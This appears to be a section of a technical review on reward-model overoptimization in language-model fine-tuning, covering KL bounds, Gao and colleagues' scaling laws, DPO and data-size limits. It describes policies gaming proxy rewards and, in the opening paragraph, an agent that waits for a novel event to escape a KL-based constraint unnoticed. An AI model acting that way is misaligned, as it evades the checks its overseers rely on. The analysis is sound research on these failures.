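An averaged limit also lets an agent save its KL for rare events. If a situation arises in one run in a thousand, an average budget of 2 nats per run permits 2,000 nats when it does. Cohen and colleagues analyze a stricter constraint, which limits the largest KL over everything the environment might do. But they prove that when the reference is a Bayesian predictor, an agent can still wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then follow a nearly optimal policy for its reward while adding little KL. The predictor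 has no data on what a trusted person would do after such an event, so it can't rule out that the person would switch to that policy.

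## Measured overoptimization curves against the predictions

If the proxy reward, the proxy error and the true reward are all sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, with variance factors σ_p², σ_e² and σ_r², the σ√(2K) ceiling applies to each of them:

proxy gain ≤ σ_p√(2K),

excess error ≤ σ_e√(2K),

−σ_r√(2K) ≤ true gain ≤ σ_r√(2K).

The lower limit in the last line also needs a light lower tail. Experimenters usually plot rewards against d = √K, where each of these limits is a straight line through the origin. The true gain may climb, level off, or rise and then fall between its two lines, so the theory does not predict the shape of the true-reward curve. All three quantities are themselves straight lines in d only when rewards and errors are jointly Gaussian and the policy is an exact tilt toward the proxy. A true-reward curve that bends downward is evidence against that special case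 but not against the bounds.

### A reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing a whole curve with human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the "gold" reward, counts as the true reward. They used this gold model to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these comparisons. The reference policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

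They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy. They then shifted every score so that the reference averaged zero, scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. This puts r̂ and r in roughly the same units, which is necessary for the error e.

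In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold curves:

best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula extrapolated well, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger models had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning a single α worked for every size.

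If the proxy and gold scores for a prompt are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ and the gold variance is 1, the true gain from best-of-n starts out at about 1.28ρd. The coefficient α is then about 1.28ρ, so a fitted α of 1 would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.8. The coefficient β has no Gaussian counterpart. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, the reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

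The gold model makes errors too. For the sample question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. The measured curves therefore describe the gap between two reward models. Errors they share cancel out of e, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to human judgment.

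### The gap that the fitted curves imply

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d eventually, but the best-of-n curves were slightly concave and a straight line fitted them badly. Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ would give a slightly convex curve, because the best-of-n gain divided by d rises slowly from 1.28σ at small n toward 1.41σ. The concavity therefore suggests that the proxy scores have a somewhat lighter upper tail than a Gaussian, in line with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured for open reward models.

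Suppose, as an approximation, that the proxy gain is γd for some slope γ. Subtracting the fitted true gain gives the excess error:

best-of-n: (γ − α)√K + βK,

reinforcement learning: (γ − α)√K + ½β√K log K.

Rescaling the proxy changes γ and therefore the first term, but not the second. For any β above zero, the second term eventually exceeds every multiple of √K. So if the errors are sub-Gaussian, neither formula can hold at every K.

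How soon the conflict appears depends on σ_e. The table uses invented but plausible coefficients, with γ = 1.2 and α = 1 for both methods, and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the sub-Gaussian ceiling on the excess error for σ_e = 0.7, and the sub-gamma ceiling σ√(2K) + cK for σ = 0.7 and c = 0.2.

| K (nats) | True gain, best-of-n | Gap, best-of-n | True gain, RL | Gap, RL | Sub-Gaussian ceiling | Sub-gamma ceiling |
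|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 2.97 | 4.77 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.78 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 7.16 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 1.78 | 4.22 | 4.95 | 9.95 |
| 64 | −4.80 | 14.40 | 1.35 | 8.25 | 7.92 | 20.72 |

With these numbers, the best-of-n gap crosses the sub-Gaussian ceiling at about 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning gap crosses it at about 52 nats. If σ_e were 0.5, the best-of-n gap would cross at 6.4 nats, within the range Gao and colleagues covered. Measurements over 10 nats can therefore rule out a small variance factor, but they cannot show that the errors have no finite variance factor.

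The sub-gamma ceiling has the same two terms as the best-of-n gap, one in √K and one in K, so errors with an exponential tail could sustain that gap however large K gets. For the logarithmic formula, a tail like exp(−x²/(β log x)²), barely heavier than a Gaussian's, would be enough. Gao and colleagues also tried d(α − βd^s) for reinforcement learning, and the best fits had a small exponent s, so the gap again grew only a little faster than √K.

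The proxy gain grows only like √K, so if the gap keeps growing like K, the rest of it must come from falling true reward. True reward cannot fall in proportion to K if its lower tail is sub-Gaussian, so there would have to be a heavier tail among responses that the gold model scores very low. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model setup with a 70-billion-parameter judge and looked at the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions leaned toward low scores, with a skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a reversed exponential. This is consistent with a heavy lower tail, but so small a sample reveals little about the part of the tail that matters at large K. In any case, the gap cannot exceed the proxy model's largest error, so its growth in proportion to K must eventually stop.

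The ceilings also show where the reinforcement learning formula breaks down at small K. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably does not hold there. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with factor 1, no policy can have a true gain above 1.41d, and with the coefficients in the table, the formula exceeds that limit when K is below 0.13 nats.

### When a ceiling on true reward turns down

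Mroueh gives a condition under which the upper limit on true reward itself rises and then falls. Let K* be the KL that a developer would reach by tuning on the true reward with the same strength λ. Mroueh's ceiling on the true gain is the proxy gain minus a term for how much the proxy overrates the outputs of that ideally tuned policy. If this term is at least δK* for some fixed δ above 0, then

true gain ≤ σ_p√(2K) − δK*.

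For Gaussian rewards, K* is a fixed fraction of K, so the right-hand side has the same form as the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd). Mroueh proposes that this explains the dip that Gao and colleagues measured.

The condition is hard to meet, however. Let r and e be independent Gaussians with variance 1. The overrating term is then λ/2, while K* is λ²/2, so the condition holds only for λ up to 1/δ. At that point d = 1/δ, which is always halfway to the ceiling's peak, since 2d − ½δd² peaks at d = 2/δ. The condition has to fail before the peak because true reward never falls in this example. Correlated Gaussians do not help, since the overrating term still grows only in proportion to λ. For the condition to hold beyond the peak, the overrating has to grow faster than Gaussian errors allow, which is also what a gap growing like K requires. Mroueh's condition therefore describes the dip in the terms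 of the theory but does not explain why a reward model would overrate that steeply.

### What a KL penalty changed

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward, both while reward was rising and while it was falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. This is consistent with the bounds, since a policy can increase K through changes that affect neither reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Repeated small tilts in the same direction produce the same growth.

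The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. Policy size affects the bound only through the distribution of proxy errors under the reference policy, so this result suggests that the same reward model's errors were distributed similarly under the two references.

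The result most relevant to KL limits comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of penalty strengths, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so all of the additional proxy gain was excess error. The penalty acted like early stopping because it made training settle at a smaller KL but did not improve the best true reward available at any KL. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they caution that the finding may be sensitive to training settings.

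This result is a problem for the simplest model of overoptimization, in which r and e are independent Gaussians. In that model, a policy that moves closer to the exact tilt at a fixed K gains true reward and error in fixed proportion, so a more efficient optimizer should also have raised the gold score. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of K. Gao and colleagues do not know why this limit led to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

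Their formula also gives a forecast for developers who collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model k times along the way. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the true gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k),

an improvement of βd log k over a single round. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds but leave that number open. The ceiling on true gain supplies a limit. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with factor 1, the forecast is impossible once a round covers less than d = exp((α − 1.41)/β). With the coefficients in the table that is 0.36, so a total distance of d = 4 allows at most 11 rounds.

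### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO, IPO and SLiC also overoptimize. IPO and SLiC replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven penalty strengths each. In place of the true reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

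As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. With looser penalties, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the data, then fell as KL kept growing. The smallest model reached the highest KL and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized later. At the same penalty strength, IPO kept KL lower than the other two methods did.

The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the first formula. The data therefore do not distinguish a fall that grows like K from one that grows like √K log K, although the two require different error tails. A win rate cannot fall below zero, so neither formula in d can describe it at large K.

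DPO has no explicit proxy, but its implicit reward, the penalty strength times log w, can serve as one, which gives a gap to compare with the bounds. By the Jeffreys identity, the implicit proxy gain is the penalty strength times the sum of KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π). Rafailov and colleagues estimated both divergences and found the same hump-shaped curve against each. A developer who also had true rewards in the same units could subtract the true gain from the implicit proxy gain to get the excess error.

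They trace the problem to a loss that leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever tuning changes the probabilities of those two by the same factor, however much probability goes to the third. If the reference gives the responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a policy that splits all its probability evenly between the first two has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference. A policy that puts almost all its probability on the third and splits the rest evenly has the same loss, but its KL divergence is nearly 4.6 nats. In a small simulated decision problem, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

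Some common diagnostics did not detect the fall in win rate. Within any one model size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses had no visible relation to the win rate. Correcting for DPO's tendency to write longer answers changed the curve but did not remove the fall.

### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and that below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. They could not find a simple formula relating α and β to the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues addressed that question using their upper bound on true gain, σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of relevant responses.

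The logarithm comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given prompt. In the model, the comparisons give no information about any other response. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Conversely, a developer who compares every pair among √(2M) responses obtains a full ranking of them, which lets a policy gain nearly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both budgets are large. The upper and lower limits on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM).

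This ceiling flattens as K grows but never declines. The proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy gain equals the average true gain for every policy tuned on the data. Limited data alone would therefore make further optimization useless but not harmful. A dip appears only when a reward model departs from that ideal and its predictions for unfamiliar responses carry more confidence than the comparisons justify.

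The 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses that a 4-billion-parameter chat model had written to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for n up to 8,192 (8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold gain over all n. They also reweighted the same responses by an exponential tilt. They trained no policy, so the experiment tests selection but not reinforcement learning.

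For each proxy, they fitted the peak gain with a + b · f(M), for four choices of f. The table gives the share of variance each fit explains (R²) in four of the ten settings. "Noisy" labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped about a third of them.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
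| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The choice between √log M and log M is much closer. For the 0.6B proxy, the paired tests found no significant difference, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted better in the tests.

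The two are so hard to separate because log M varies little over the range of M. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. Over this interval √log M is almost linear in log M, and a linear fit explains 99.8 percent of its variance. A much wider range would require far more comparisons, because log M doubles only when M is squared.

Three features of the design limit what the good fits prove about the theorem:

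- The constants a and b are free, so R² tests the curvature in M but not whether the gains stay below σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). That comparison would need a value for p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylized quantity.
- The evaluation prompts are new, so their responses do not appear in any comparison. Read literally, the model gives no gain on such responses. Reward models generalize, and p stands in for that ability without explaining it.
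- The peak is the best n according to the gold scores on the evaluation prompts. A developer who cannot see the true reward does not know where to stop, and will land on one side of the peak or the other.

Given the first two points, the formula is a good empirical regularity with a plausible explanation. The third point affects how to use it, because the formula describes how much true reward is available but is only a rough guide to the KL at which to stop.

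### The best possible reward at each KL

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training methods with their estimated frontier, the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL, on the safety and summarization tasks. The methods were best-of-n, PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. PPO and GRPO are sensitive to their settings, so the team tried 13 to 15 for each method on each task. The table gives the largest reward gain over the range of KL that the frontier covers.

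| Task | Largest KL (nats) | Frontier | Best-of-n | GRPO, best run | PPO, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9.14 | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | 7.96 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n came within 2 percent of the frontier on both tasks. At the largest KL this closeness is partly an artifact of the estimation method, but best-of-n also stayed on or near the frontier at smaller KL. The reinforcement learning methods stayed well below the frontier throughout, and their best runs reached 55 to 77 percent of the largest gain. The two PPO runs with the highest gains on summaries were very noisy, and the best of the steadier runs reached a gain of 0.187. PPO's results depended heavily on the settings, with gains on the safety task ranging from 0.92 to 2.08.

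The formula in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' paper gives √K growth for Gaussian rewards, so their claim to have disproved √K growth fails in that case. Dividing the gain by √K at each point of the frontier would show whether √K growth holds for a particular model and reward. For a Gaussian reward, this ratio is constant at 1.41σ. For a centred exponential reward with variance 1, it rises from 2.15 at 1 nat to about 3.7 at 8 nats, and for a bounded reward it must eventually fall. The paper bases its claim on the formula and does not report the ratio. If the frontier did bend away from a square root, the direction of the bend would indicate how heavy the upper tail of the reward is.

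These experiments use one reward both to optimize the policies and to evaluate them. The frontier is an upper bound on proxy gain, and the gap between it and PPO or GRPO is the slack in the change-of-measure inequality, applied to the reward instead of the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this gap as room for better algorithms. On the safety task, an optimizer that matched best-of-n would raise the reward by about 0.6, but how much of that would be an improvement in true reward depends on the reward model's errors. When a KL penalty brought the policies of Gao and colleagues closer to the proxy's frontier, the gold reward did not improve.
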